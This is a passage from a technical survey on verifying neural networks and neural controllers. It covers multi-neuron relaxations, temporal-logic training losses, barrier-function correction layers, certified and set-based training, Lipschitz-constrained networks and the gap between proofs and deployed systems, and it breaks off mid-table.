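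Relaxations that treat several quantities together can give tighter bounds. In this example, adding the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which is true because x1 is at most 1, lowers the upper bound on the output to exactly 1. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also adds inequalities, known as cutting planes, to tighten its bounds.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that even the tightest relaxation of each whole layer can fail. In their example, the first layer produces two numbers, u1 and u2. The reachable pairs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments, one from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and one from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is never below 1 on these pairs.

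Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The relaxation therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 raises the error to at least 1,000, so the error has no upper limit.

Relaxing several layers together solves this example. But for any fixed percentage of layers relaxed together, short of 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the relaxation still fails. They separate the two parts of the network with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, adding enough of them that no group of layers relaxed together includes both parts. They prove similar results for sigmoid and tanh activations.

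The verifier can overcome this limitation by splitting the inputs into pieces. If the values reachable from each piece stay convex at every layer, the tightest relaxation of each layer gives exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that a branch-and-bound method using this relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than one that treats neurons separately, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. However, each piece takes more computation, so the total time may not fall. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially, as expected from the NP-hardness result.

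### When can a check still be fast?

One option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Incomplete verifiers and statistical methods do not have to decide every case, so the hardness results for complete verifiers do not apply to them.

Checking a smaller region also makes verification easier, because fewer neurons are unstable there, but covering a large input space with small regions can take as much computation as the original problem.

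Engineers can also choose a network that is easy to verify. For example, they could require that a cruise controller's command never fall as the gap grows and never rise with the car's own speed, if the other inputs stay fixed. The highest command over any range of gaps and speeds then occurs at the largest gap and lowest speed, so a single evaluation finds it exactly. A ReLU network has this property if it receives the speed with its sign reversed and none of its weights are negative. But such a network can't represent a controller whose command must rise and then fall as one of its inputs increases.

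## How can a temporal requirement be built into training?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what the engineer wants. A loss can reward accurate forecasts or smooth driving without including a rule such as "keep a safe distance". *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) uses the term property-driven training for methods that train a network directly on a specification. Some tools compile the specification into the loss, and others build it into the network's architecture, for example as a final layer that corrects each output.

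### The STL margin as a loss

The STL margin rises as a run moves further from violating the formula, so its negative can serve as a loss. For a controller, the training program simulates a run, computes the margin and works backwards to find how a small change in each weight would affect the margin. The plant equations must be differentiable, because an early command affects the margin only through the states that follow it.

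In the invented cruise control run, the distance to spare was smallest at the third second, when it was 11 metres. If the car had accelerated by an extra 1 metre per second squared during the first second, then by the third second, ignoring lag and drag, it would be 1 metre per second faster and 2.5 metres further forward. The distance to spare would be 2.5 + 1.4 = 3.9 metres smaller. The same change during the third second would reduce it by only 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 metres. Training therefore pushes the network to lower both commands, but about twice as strongly for the earlier one.

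The exact margin depends on a single moment. At the fourth second the car has 12 metres to spare, and raising this to 13 would leave the minimum at 11. Minimums and maximums also have kinks, where the derivative does not exist. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, replace them with smooth versions:

- max_γ(a, b) = γ · ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))
- min_γ(a, b) = −max_γ(−a, −b)

The number γ sets the amount of smoothing, and both functions approach the exact ones as γ shrinks to zero. With γ = 1, the smoothed margin of the cruise control run is 10.7. Adding a little distance at the third second raises the margin by 73% of the amount added, and at the fourth second by 27%.

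### When the smoothed margin has the wrong sign

The same run's margin for slowing to 25 metres per second within four seconds was −5, the largest of −5, −7, −9, −10 and −5. Smoothing changes it as follows:

| γ | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.93 |
| 1 | −4.23 |
| 2 | −3.10 |
| 5 | +1.25 |

At γ = 5 the smoothed margin is positive, although the car never drops below 30 metres per second. The smoothed maximum adds a contribution from every moment, so it can be positive even when all five moments fail the requirement.

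With n values, the smoothed maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most γ · ln n. In this example that bound is 5 × ln 5 ≈ 8, so only a smoothed margin above about 8 would guarantee that the run satisfies the formula. The smoothed minimum can be below the true minimum by up to the same amount. A positive smoothed margin therefore guarantees that a run satisfies an "always" formula, but a run that satisfies the formula may still have a negative smoothed margin. For formulas that combine "always" and "eventually", the smoothed margin can be too high or too low.

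### Which smooth logic trains best?

A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning any formula into a differentiable function. Such logics differ in how they treat "and". Suppose two requirements have losses of 3 and 1, where zero means satisfied. Taking the maximum gives 3, and reducing only the smaller loss leaves the result at 3. Adding the losses gives 4, and reducing either one lowers the total, but writing the same requirement twice doubles its loss.

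Every differentiable logic has some drawback of this kind. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 result by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no smooth "and" can have three desirable properties at once: improving either part helps, repeating a part changes nothing, and the grouping of the parts does not matter. The smoothed maximum lacks the second property, because max_γ(a, a) is a + γ · ln 2 instead of a.

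It is still unclear which logic suits training best, according to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026). *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes a library that implements the main logics together, so they can be compared directly. According to Chevallier and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan concluded that the size of the derivatives matters more for learning than properties such as rewarding every partial improvement.

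*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) proposes a logic built from sums and smoothed maximums. It reports that a network's performance under attack (a deliberate search for violations) correlates well with whether a verifier can prove the constraint, and that this distinguishes the logic from other leading methods. The correlation could help engineers decide which networks to try to verify, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular network.

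### A loss function with a machine-checked proof

Programmers who write a temporal loss by hand can make mistakes. Chevallier and colleagues found that the code for an earlier method, published in 2020, was incomplete and differed from the mathematics in its paper. Part of the problem was the end of a recording, where "p holds at the next step" has no next step to refer to. Chevallier and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite recordings with two "next" operators, one of which is false at the last step and the other true.

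They defined the logic, the loss and the loss's derivative in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved two main facts:

- As γ tends to zero, the loss on a run tends to zero exactly when the run satisfies the formula.
- The function that computes the derivative is correct.

Isabelle then generates the program code from these definitions, and the training library PyTorch calls that code.

The theorems cover the loss on a given run, but not the trained network or the runs it will produce. They also assume exact real numbers, whereas the code rounds. The proof does not cover PyTorch or the function that converts positions into the distances and speeds in the formula.

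GradSTL extends the approach to STL and to signals sampled at irregular times. Chevallier and colleagues proved that, as γ tends to zero, a positive value means the formula is satisfied and a negative value means it is violated. The size of the value is less informative, because the calculation handles time windows by comparing margins with elapsed time. Suppose a car must keep its distance for five seconds, and its only violation is being 10 metres too close after one second. For small γ, the published definition gives a value of about −1 instead of −10. Moving the car a metre further away barely changes this value, so the gradient is almost no help in correcting the violation.

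### What training with a temporal loss achieved

Chevallier and colleagues trained a network to imitate a demonstrated path of 100 points while satisfying an LTL formula. The total loss is the imitation loss plus the formula's loss, with equal weights.

| Requirement | Imitation loss | Formula's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0587 | – |
| Avoid a disc | 0.0681 | 0.0263 |
| Visit two points | 0.0694 | 0.0448 |
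| Keep y at most 0.4 until x reaches 0.6 | 0.0688 | 0.0193 |
| Avoid a disc, touch a point and keep y at most 0.8 | 0.0807 | 0.0284 |
| Visit two points in an order that requires a loop | 0.0800 | 0.0486 |

The requirements raised the imitation loss by 16% to 37%. Chevallier and colleagues judge from plots of the paths that most requirements are met, perhaps with slight violations. They do not report how often the requirements are met over many runs.

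The losses were smoothed with γ = 0.005, the lowest value that gave stable results. With 100 points, even a path that stays far from the disc has a loss of 0.005 × ln 101 ≈ 0.023, so most of the 0.0263 loss comes from smoothing. By contrast, the loss of 0.0448 for visiting two points implies that the path's nearest sample misses one of them by at least 0.04, on a map where the two points are 0.68 apart.

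Nested operators can make training much slower. A formula for visiting four points in order nests four "eventually" operators, which can take up to t⁴ evaluations for t time steps, or 100 million for 100 steps. Splitting it into two pairs joined by "and" reduces this to 2t², or 20,000. In one test, each training step took over 70 times as long with the fully nested formula as with the split one. The split formula also permits other orders of visiting the points, but the network still learned the intended double loop, probably because it could produce only smooth paths.

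The loss is computed only at sampled moments, so it can be low even if the path violates the requirement between them. When Chevallier and colleagues optimised a path of 50 points directly, without a network, the path sped up and crossed a disc of radius 0.1 that it was meant to avoid, with no sample landing inside. Adding limits on speed and acceleration produced a path around the disc. But the speed limit of 0.15 per step would still allow a straight step that cuts 0.034 into the disc without either endpoint being inside.

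A low loss on training runs, like good results on test runs, does not prove that the network will meet the requirement on other runs. Certified training instead minimises a proven upper bound on the loss over a whole region of inputs. Another approach corrects the network's output while the network is in use.

### Correcting a forecast

*STLnet* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to train predictors whose forecasts should satisfy an STL formula. A "student" network makes a forecast, and a "teacher" finds the closest sequence of values that satisfies the formula. The student then learns from both the true data and the corrected sequence. After training, an engineer can use the student alone or keep the correction step.

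Before training, STLnet rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, each of which gives permitted ranges for certain values. For example, a formula might require all four values in a forecast to be at least 1 and at least one of the last three to be at most 5. This gives three alternatives, one for each value that could be at most 5. If the student forecasts 0, 6.1, 7.2 and 0.5, the smallest correction raises the first and last values to 1, a total change of 1.5. The corrections that also lower the second or third value to 5 require total changes of 2.6 and 3.7.

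Correcting a forecast to fit one alternative is easy, because any value outside its range moves to the nearest end. But the number of alternatives can grow very quickly. If every one of ten steps must have a low value within some five-step window, there are up to 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations before STLnet removes redundant ones. STLnet builds the list once but must find the closest alternative for every forecast. If the formula can't be satisfied, the list is empty and STLnet stops before training. Each range in the published algorithm also covers only one variable, so a rule that combines distance and speed, as in cruise control, would need an extension.

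Ma and colleagues tested STLnet on artificial data with an LSTM and a transformer. The table shows three of their six properties. Corrected forecasts always satisfied the formula, as the method guarantees.

| Property and network | Satisfied without STLnet | Satisfied by student | Error without STLnet | Student's error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limit, LSTM | 92.0% | 98.3% | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
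| Limited change, LSTM | 75.6% | 97.8% | 94.3 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Unusual cases, LSTM | 59.5% | 61.9% | 8.60 | 8.53 | 7.12 |
| Resource limit, transformer | 27.8% | 89.5% | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Limited change, transformer | 49.4% | 76.1% | 105.2 | 111.7 | 111.7 |
| Unusual cases, transformer | 20.1% | 20.3% | 8.16 | 8.33 | 2.66 |

For unusual cases, nearly all of the improvement came from the correction rather than from training. The transformer satisfied the limited-change property more often, but its forecasts became 6% less accurate.

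STLnet was also tested on forecasts of air pollution in Beijing, where it raised the average satisfaction rate from 20% to over 70% and, for forecasts 18 steps ahead, reduced the error from 162 to 132. The guarantee covers only the forecast, so if actual pollution exceeds the "reasonable range" in the formula, the correction will move an accurate forecast away from the truth.

### Correcting a controller's command

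A controller has to act before it knows the rest of the run, so it can't correct the whole sequence afterwards. Liu, Mehdipour and Belta (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead correct each command with a barrier function b. Here b is positive in safe states, the opposite of the sign convention used for barrier functions earlier. The correction makes the smallest change to the network's command that satisfies

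b(next) ≥ (1 − α) · b(now), with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres behind another, and its command sets the speed at which the gap closes. Let b be the gap minus 10 metres, let α be 0.1, and let each step last 0.1 seconds. At a gap of 12 metres, b is 2 and may shrink by at most 0.2 in one step, so the gap may close at up to 2 metres per second. The correction reduces a network output of 5 to 2 and leaves an output of 1 unchanged. Since b never shrinks by more than 10% per step, it never becomes negative.

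In this method, the network learns the task and the correction handles safety, so engineers can add obstacles without retraining. However, the network may keep outputting commands that the correction changes, which may cause the task to fail.

A BarrierNet layer makes the correction part of the network. At each control step, it solves a quadratic program to find the command closest to the one the earlier layers proposed, subject to linear inequalities from the barrier functions and the limits on commands. The solution is differentiable, so training can adjust the earlier layers to account for the correction.

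The layer can also enforce "eventually" with a barrier that tightens over time. For example, a robot 5 metres from the centre of a target might have two seconds to get within 1 metre of the centre. The barrier could require the robot to be at most 5.2 − 2.2t metres from the centre after t seconds. This limit starts just above the robot's initial distance and falls to 0.8 metres by the deadline.

In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that such a controller satisfies its formula from every permitted starting state if the plant equations are exact, the inequalities hold continuously and the program always has a solution. Unlike a low training loss, this proof covers starting states that were not used in training. The method does not support "until", "or" or nested temporal operators, so it can't express a rule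 such as "whenever the gap is too small, widen it within three seconds".

The layer also adds computation to every control step. In the main test, a robot has to visit two regions and avoid two obstacles within five seconds. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller solves a program with two unknowns and up to four barrier inequalities, for a total of 50 programs per run. Training also has to solve these programs and compute their derivatives. Over 500 iterations, that is 25,000 programs for each starting state in a batch.

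### When no command satisfies the constraints

In the car-following example, suppose the car can't reduce its closing speed below 3 metres per second. With 4 metres to spare, it may close at up to 4 metres per second, so 3 is allowed. After four steps at that speed, 2.8 metres remain, so the limit is 2.8 metres per second and no available command satisfies the inequality. Setting α to 0.2 would allow a closing speed of 3 metres per second until less than 1.5 metres remained, when the same problem would occur.

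In an earlier version of the method by Liu and colleagues, training often ended early because a program had no solution. The 2025 version lets the network vary settings similar to α during a run. It also adds a term to the training objective that rewards states from which the program has a solution. This makes failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

In the experiments, the limits on commands were moved from the program to the formula used for training after an initial phase. The layer could then return commands that the robot couldn't carry out, and only training discouraged this.

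| Controller | Highest average margin during training | Paths from ten starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier layer with random settings, untrained | negative (no training) | miss the second region |
| Ordinary network trained on the margin | usually below the trained barrier layers | some cross an obstacle |
| Barrier layer, settings fixed during a run | about 0.45 | some cross an obstacle |
| Barrier layer, varying settings | about 0.6 | all satisfy the formula |
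| Same, with the term for solvable programs | about 0.7 | all satisfy the formula |

Some paths cross an obstacle despite a barrier layer, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. One likely cause is that the program runs only every 0.1 seconds, while the theorem requires the inequalities to hold continuously. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur between control steps and leave this to future work.

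### When the plant model is wrong

In the car-following example, the model calculates how fast the gap closes from the command alone. If the car in front is driving 1 metre per second slower than in the model, the gap closes by an extra 0.1 metres per step. If the network keeps commanding a higher speed than the correction allows, the correction sets b(next) to 0.9 · b(now) in the model, but the true value is 0.1 lower. The gap then settles towards 9 metres, one metre below the limit, even though the program has a solution at every step.

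In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Nishioka and Belta (2021) train networks to imitate a system whose equations are unknown. They estimate how uncertain the imitation is and tighten the barrier inequality by a chosen multiple of that uncertainty. They state that this improves safety but can't fully guarantee it, because the estimate may be biased and the true error may exceed the added margin. They therefore stop the system during data collection whenever a barrier value reaches zero.

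## Does training for verifiability make the check cheaper?

Training a network to be verifiable can make the final check more than a hundred times faster. But the training usually takes longer, and the network often performs worse on ordinary inputs. Whether this approach saves time overall depends on how hard the check is and how often engineers have to repeat it.

### Training on a proven bound

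Ordinary training evaluates the loss at individual inputs. Certified training passes a region of inputs through the network, as a verifier would, and computes an upper bound on the worst loss in that region. It then adjusts the weights to lower the bound.

Suppose the two-neuron network from earlier has adjustable output weights a and b, so that y = a·ReLU(x1 + x2) + b·ReLU(x1 − x2). With a = b = 1, the largest output is 2, so the requirement y ≤ 2.5 holds and training on individual points to meet it would not change the weights. But the interval bound is 2a + b = 3, which is too high to prove the requirement. Lowering a by 0.2 and b by 0.1 reduces the bound to 2.5, which proves it, but also reduces the largest output from 2 to 1.7. The network is now less accurate on any input for which it correctly output 2.

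Adversarial training also considers a region, but it searches for a bad input there and trains on what it finds. The search can miss the worst input, so it may underestimate the loss, whereas certified training overestimates it. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the best current methods use plain interval bounds, even though these are relatively loose. Interval training originally had to start with tiny regions and enlarge them over hundreds of passes through the data to remain stable. It minimises a weighted sum,

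κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss),

where lowering κ towards zero puts more weight on the guarantee.

Two newer methods make the certified loss less strict. SABR bounds the loss over a smaller box inside the region, centred on an input found by an attack. This is not an upper bound for the whole region, so even a loss of zero would not prove the network robust across the region without a separate check. MTL-IBP mixes the certified loss with the loss at an input found by an attack.

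Researchers usually compare such methods at one setting each, which can favour whichever method suits that setting. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy each method can reach. They found that recent advances are much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially when the permitted input changes are large. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

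### Robust networks can still be hard to verify

A network can resist every known attack and still have output bounds too loose to prove it robust. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, measured this on classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-10), allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range. Their method encloses the network's possible outputs in a zonotope and trains the network to shrink the zonotope and move its centre towards the right answer.

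| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under attack | Proved with one zonotope pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.0% | 67.4% | 0% |
| Intervals (IBP) | 46.5% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| SABR | 54.2% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Set-based | 63.9% | 55.2% | 37.8% |

The adversarially trained network was the most accurate, with or without an attack, but the fast check could not prove it robust on any image. A slower verifier might prove robustness for many images. Koller and colleagues cite verification times of up to 34 hours for handwritten-digit classifiers, whereas their single zonotope pass takes about 30 minutes for 10,000 digit images.

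Set-based training lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points compared with adversarial training. On handwritten digits, the drop was under one point, and the fast check verified 96% of images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset of photographs, the check verified only 0.02% of images after set-based training and 3.7% after SABR, so being easy to check on one task does not guarantee the same on another.

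### A controller trained on points and one trained on sets

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the training program draws a box around the observed state and computes a zonotope that contains every action the controller could choose for a state in the box. The program carries out the action at the zonotope's centre and penalises the zonotope's width, which encourages the controller to choose similar actions in similar states.

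The navigation task in ARCH-COMP tests whether training for verifiability makes a closed loop easier to verify. A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3). It must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 in both coordinates, and after six seconds both its coordinates must be within 0.5 of zero. The controller acts every 0.2 seconds, so it makes 30 decisions. Sasaki and colleagues give results for two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

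| Tool | Controller trained on points | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved, 412 s | proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved, 135 s | proved, 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | proved, 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | proved, 33 s |

Most of the reduction in verification time seems to come from less splitting. CORA could verify the point-trained controller only by splitting the problem repeatedly. CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 640 pieces for that controller and 25 for the set-trained one. The number of pieces fell by a factor of 26, but the time fell by only a factor of 6, probably because the tool processes many pieces in parallel.

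CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers meet the requirement, so the set-trained one was easier to verify but no safer by this test. The benchmark has only one controller of each kind, and other training runs could give different ratios.

In a broader comparison with five random seeds per method, Wendl and colleagues could verify set-trained controllers for sensor errors up to nine times as large as they could for controllers trained by other methods. Controllers trained against a particular attack resisted that attack, but their proven worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary controllers. The set-trained controllers were more cautious. For example, a quadrotor moving vertically flew more slowly and reached its goal later with a set-trained controller than with an ordinary one.

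### CT-BaB: splitting the region during training

The boxes in set-based training are small because each surrounds one observed state. But a Lyapunov certificate's one-step condition must hold throughout a region of interest, and bounds over such a large region are usually far too loose to train on. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) solve this by splitting the region during training, a method they call CT-BaB.

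In a simplified example, the next state is x + u, the controller computes u = −kx, and each step must shrink the state by at least 10%. For positive states this means (1 − k)x ≤ 0.9x, which is true for any k between 0.1 and 1. The usual alternative, counterexample-guided training, corrects the controller only at states where the condition fails, so it stops raising k once k reaches 0.1.

A verifier that bounds the two sides separately has to prove a stronger condition, that (1 − k)b ≤ 0.9a on each piece from a to b. To cover the states from 0.25 to 1, it needs at least 25 pieces if k = 0.15, three if k = 0.5 and only one if k = 0.8. Training on the bound therefore pushes k up and makes the later check easier, even though the controller met the requirement from the start.

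CT-BaB trains the controller and the Lyapunov function V together:

1. It cuts the region of interest into a grid of boxes.
2. For each box, it uses CROWN to compute an upper bound on how badly any state violates the condition. A state passes if V falls by the required fraction and the next state stays in the region of interest. A state also passes if V is at or above a chosen level there, because the guarantee does not cover such states.
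3. It adjusts the weights to lower the bounds that are still positive. A small extra term trains on violations found by an attack.
4. After each pass through the boxes, it cuts every unproven box in two, along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss.
5. When training ends, it gives the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the undecided ones further.

The program could satisfy the condition trivially by making V large almost everywhere, but the guarantee would then cover hardly any states. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty term for guaranteed regions smaller than a chosen share of the region of interest.

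They compare CT-BaB with a counterexample-guided method that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. The two hardest problems involve a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The controller receives the full state in one problem and an estimate from lidar readings in the other.

| Problem and method | Training | Final check | Total | Volume of guaranteed region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, counterexample-guided | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
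| Full state, CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
| Lidar, counterexample-guided | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Lidar, CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With the full state, the check became 80 times faster, but training took 11 times as long, so the total time rose by about a fifth. With lidar, the total time fell by more than two thirds. Results on the smaller problems were also mixed. The total time fell from 8.9 minutes to 1.7 for a pendulum whose full state is known, but rose from 8.8 minutes to 11.9 for one whose state is estimated.

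The times alone understate the benefit, because CT-BaB's proofs cover larger regions. The volume grew by a factor of 16 with the full state and 164 with lidar. Because these problems have six and eight dimensions, the regions are only about 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Even the enlarged regions fill only about 1% and 0.1% of their regions of interest, compared with 88% for the pendulum with a known state and a strong motor.

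### How much of the gain comes from the training?

Some of CT-BaB's speed comes from reusing the boxes rather than from better weights. When α,β-CROWN had to start splitting from scratch, the full-state check took 144 seconds instead of 49. That is still 27 times faster than the check for the counterexample-guided controller, so the weights account for most of the improvement in the full-state case. With lidar, the check from scratch had not finished after 12 hours, so reusing the boxes was necessary to finish within that time.

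Training also left a lot of work for the final check. For the full-state quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training, and CROWN could prove 95.6% of them at the end. For the lidar version, it could prove 94% of 20 million boxes. More than a million boxes remained undecided in each case, and any of them could have contained a violation. α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion subproblems to finish the lidar proof.

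Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the final check may fail. Engineers can then continue training, but this may never succeed if the system has too many dimensions. Their largest problem has eight dimensions, and its controller has only eight neurons in each hidden layer.

The α,β-CROWN team has also made a VNN-COMP benchmark from this approach. Ladner and colleagues report that its controllers and Lyapunov functions come from CT-BaB training, and that a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's equations. Each test covers a random ring of states where the Lyapunov function V lies between two values. The quadrotor proofs apply to the approximating network, as with the approximated plants in Hashemi and colleagues' case studies.

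A better verifier can speed up the check by a similar amount without certified training. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) chooses training states by estimating the boundary of the stable region, and extends the verifier α,β-CROWN to continuous-time systems. It reports checks up to 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a general-purpose solver, and guaranteed regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. Published speed-ups therefore depend heavily on the baseline verifier and training method.

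### Restricting the network instead

Another way to reduce the computation needed for verification is to build the network so that part of the property always holds. CT-BaB does this to a limited extent in its quadrotor problems, which use a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀ(cI + RᵀR)x with c > 0, where x is measured from the target state. V is positive everywhere except at the target for any matrix R, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases and that the state stays in the region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends this to more flexible networks. Some of its functions contain squares, so its verifier has to solve mixed-integer quadratic programs instead of linear ones. The method can also enlarge the proven region after training without changing the weights.

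Engineers can also build a network so that its Lipschitz constant is at most a known value K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains that if the sign of the output f(x) decides between two classes, the class stays the same for any change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K. The check therefore takes a single division. For example, if f(x) = 1.2 and K = 2, the guaranteed radius is 0.6.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so engineers usually multiply the constants of the individual layers, as *LiST* (2026) describes. The product can be much larger than the true constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Together the two layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

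Orthogonal matrices reduce this problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a stack of them does too. But the restriction rules out many useful operations. Hu and colleagues prove that if a filter slides over a single-channel image, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances between images, it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign, so it can't blur the image or detect edges.

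Partly for this reason, earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks fitted even small datasets poorly and did much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most had no more than 32 million parameters. LipNeXt combines orthogonal matrices with simple shifts and has versions with one to two billion parameters. For input changes of size 1, it raises the share of ImageNet images provably classified correctly by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. It leaves out attention layers because their Lipschitz constants are hard to control.

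For a classifier, the value of K alone matters little, because rescaling the scores changes K and the winning class's lead by the same factor. How strongly training widens the lead relative to K matters more, and a setting called the temperature controls this. *LiST* shows that changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the network's Lipschitz constant. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the temperature to adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness in networks that label every pixel of an image.

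A controller's outputs have physical units, so a limit on K can prevent it from responding as strongly as it needs to. If a car's braking must rise from zero to 3 metres per second squared as the gap shrinks by half a metre, K must be at least 6. With a K of 1, the braking could change by only 0.5 metres per second squared over that distance.

A small Lipschitz constant also does not prove a temporal formula. Suppose the next state is x + 0.1u and the controller has a constant of 2. From the constant alone, a verifier must allow for the gap between two runs growing by 20% per step, or by a factor of about 9,000 over fifty steps. The controller may in fact bring the runs together, but the constant limits only the size of its response, not the direction. Proving that the car keeps a safe distance would still take reachable sets or a certificate.

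### Comparing the total costs

Some computation is done once per network, and some must be repeated whenever something changes. The Lipschitz approach repeats the least. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) compute the Lipschitz constants once and store them. Their program then certifies each output by checking whether the winning score leads every other score by more than the permitted input change times the corresponding constant.

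| What changes | Ordinary training | Certified training | Lipschitz-constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted input error | Repeat the check | Repeat the check, and perhaps retrain if the error grows | Use the stored constants |
| Temporal formula | Repeat the check | Repeat the check, and perhaps retrain | The constants stay valid, but the formula needs its own proof |
| Weights | Repeat the check | Repeat the certified training and the check | Recompute the constants |

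How well certified training works for a new formula depends on the method. Set-based training penalises wide sets of actions without referring to the obstacle or the goal, so a robot trained this way should also be easier to verify for a different route. CT-BaB trains for one condition, and its boxes are small where that condition was hard to prove, so they may be of little use for another property.

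In the full-state quadrotor problem, CT-BaB took 1.51 hours in total and the counterexample-guided method took 1.24. If engineers then needed a second check of similar length on the same controller, the totals would be about 1.5 hours for CT-BaB and 2.3 for the other method. If they had to train a new controller before every check, CT-BaB would still take about a fifth longer, although each proof would cover a larger region. With lidar, CT-BaB is faster from the first controller, and ten new controllers would take 28 hours instead of 90.

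For the navigation task, Wendl and colleagues report both training times and checks similar to those in ARCH-COMP. The faster version of set-based training adds 0.2 seconds per epoch. CORA took 421 seconds longer to verify the ordinary controller than the set-trained one, so a single check makes up for the extra training time if training lasts fewer than about 2,100 epochs. With CROWN-Reach, the saving is smaller and the limit is about 550 epochs. A second version, which also passes sets through the network that estimates future rewards, adds about one second per epoch and lowers these limits to about 420 and 110 epochs.

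These figures don't include the computation needed to choose settings. Certified training has several interacting settings, including the weight on the certified loss and how fast the regions grow. Kaulen and colleagues mention an earlier comparison that needed up to 250 evaluations to tune the methods. CT-BaB needs less tuning, since Shi and colleagues adjusted only the target size of the guaranteed region for each system. They chose the largest size at which training still worked, and finding it may take several attempts.

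Lost performance recurs for as long as the network is in use. A delivery drone that flies more slowly to make its controller verifiable loses time on every trip, while an extra eight hours of verification are needed only once per version. For a product with many users and few updates, it may make more sense to keep the better-performing controller and accept the longer check, provided that the check succeeds. A particular tool may never produce a proof, as JuliaReach's failure on the point-trained robot shows.

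A check that takes little compute is useful only if it is sound. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. An earlier certification program then computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small. It certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly and robustly classified, for changes of size up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that limit that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

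## What can go wrong between a proof and the deployed system?

A proof about a neural controller applies to a mathematical model of the system. The deployed system has a physical plant, a processor that rounds numbers, and sensors whose readings nobody can fully list in advance. If any of these violates the proof's assumptions, the system can fail even though the proof is correct.

### The plant in the proof and the plant in the world

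In ARCH-COMP's single pendulum problem, the pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 from upright, and the controller has half a second to bring the angle to between 0 and 1. Three tools proved that a controller acting every 0.05 seconds meets this requirement, but immrax, which assumes the controller updates continuously, found a run in which the pendulum misses the deadline.

A simpler system shows that both verdicts can be right. Suppose a state x changes at the rate u, and the controller computes u = −x. The state starts at 1 and must be at most 0.6 after half a second.

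| How the command reaches the plant | x after 0.5 s | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
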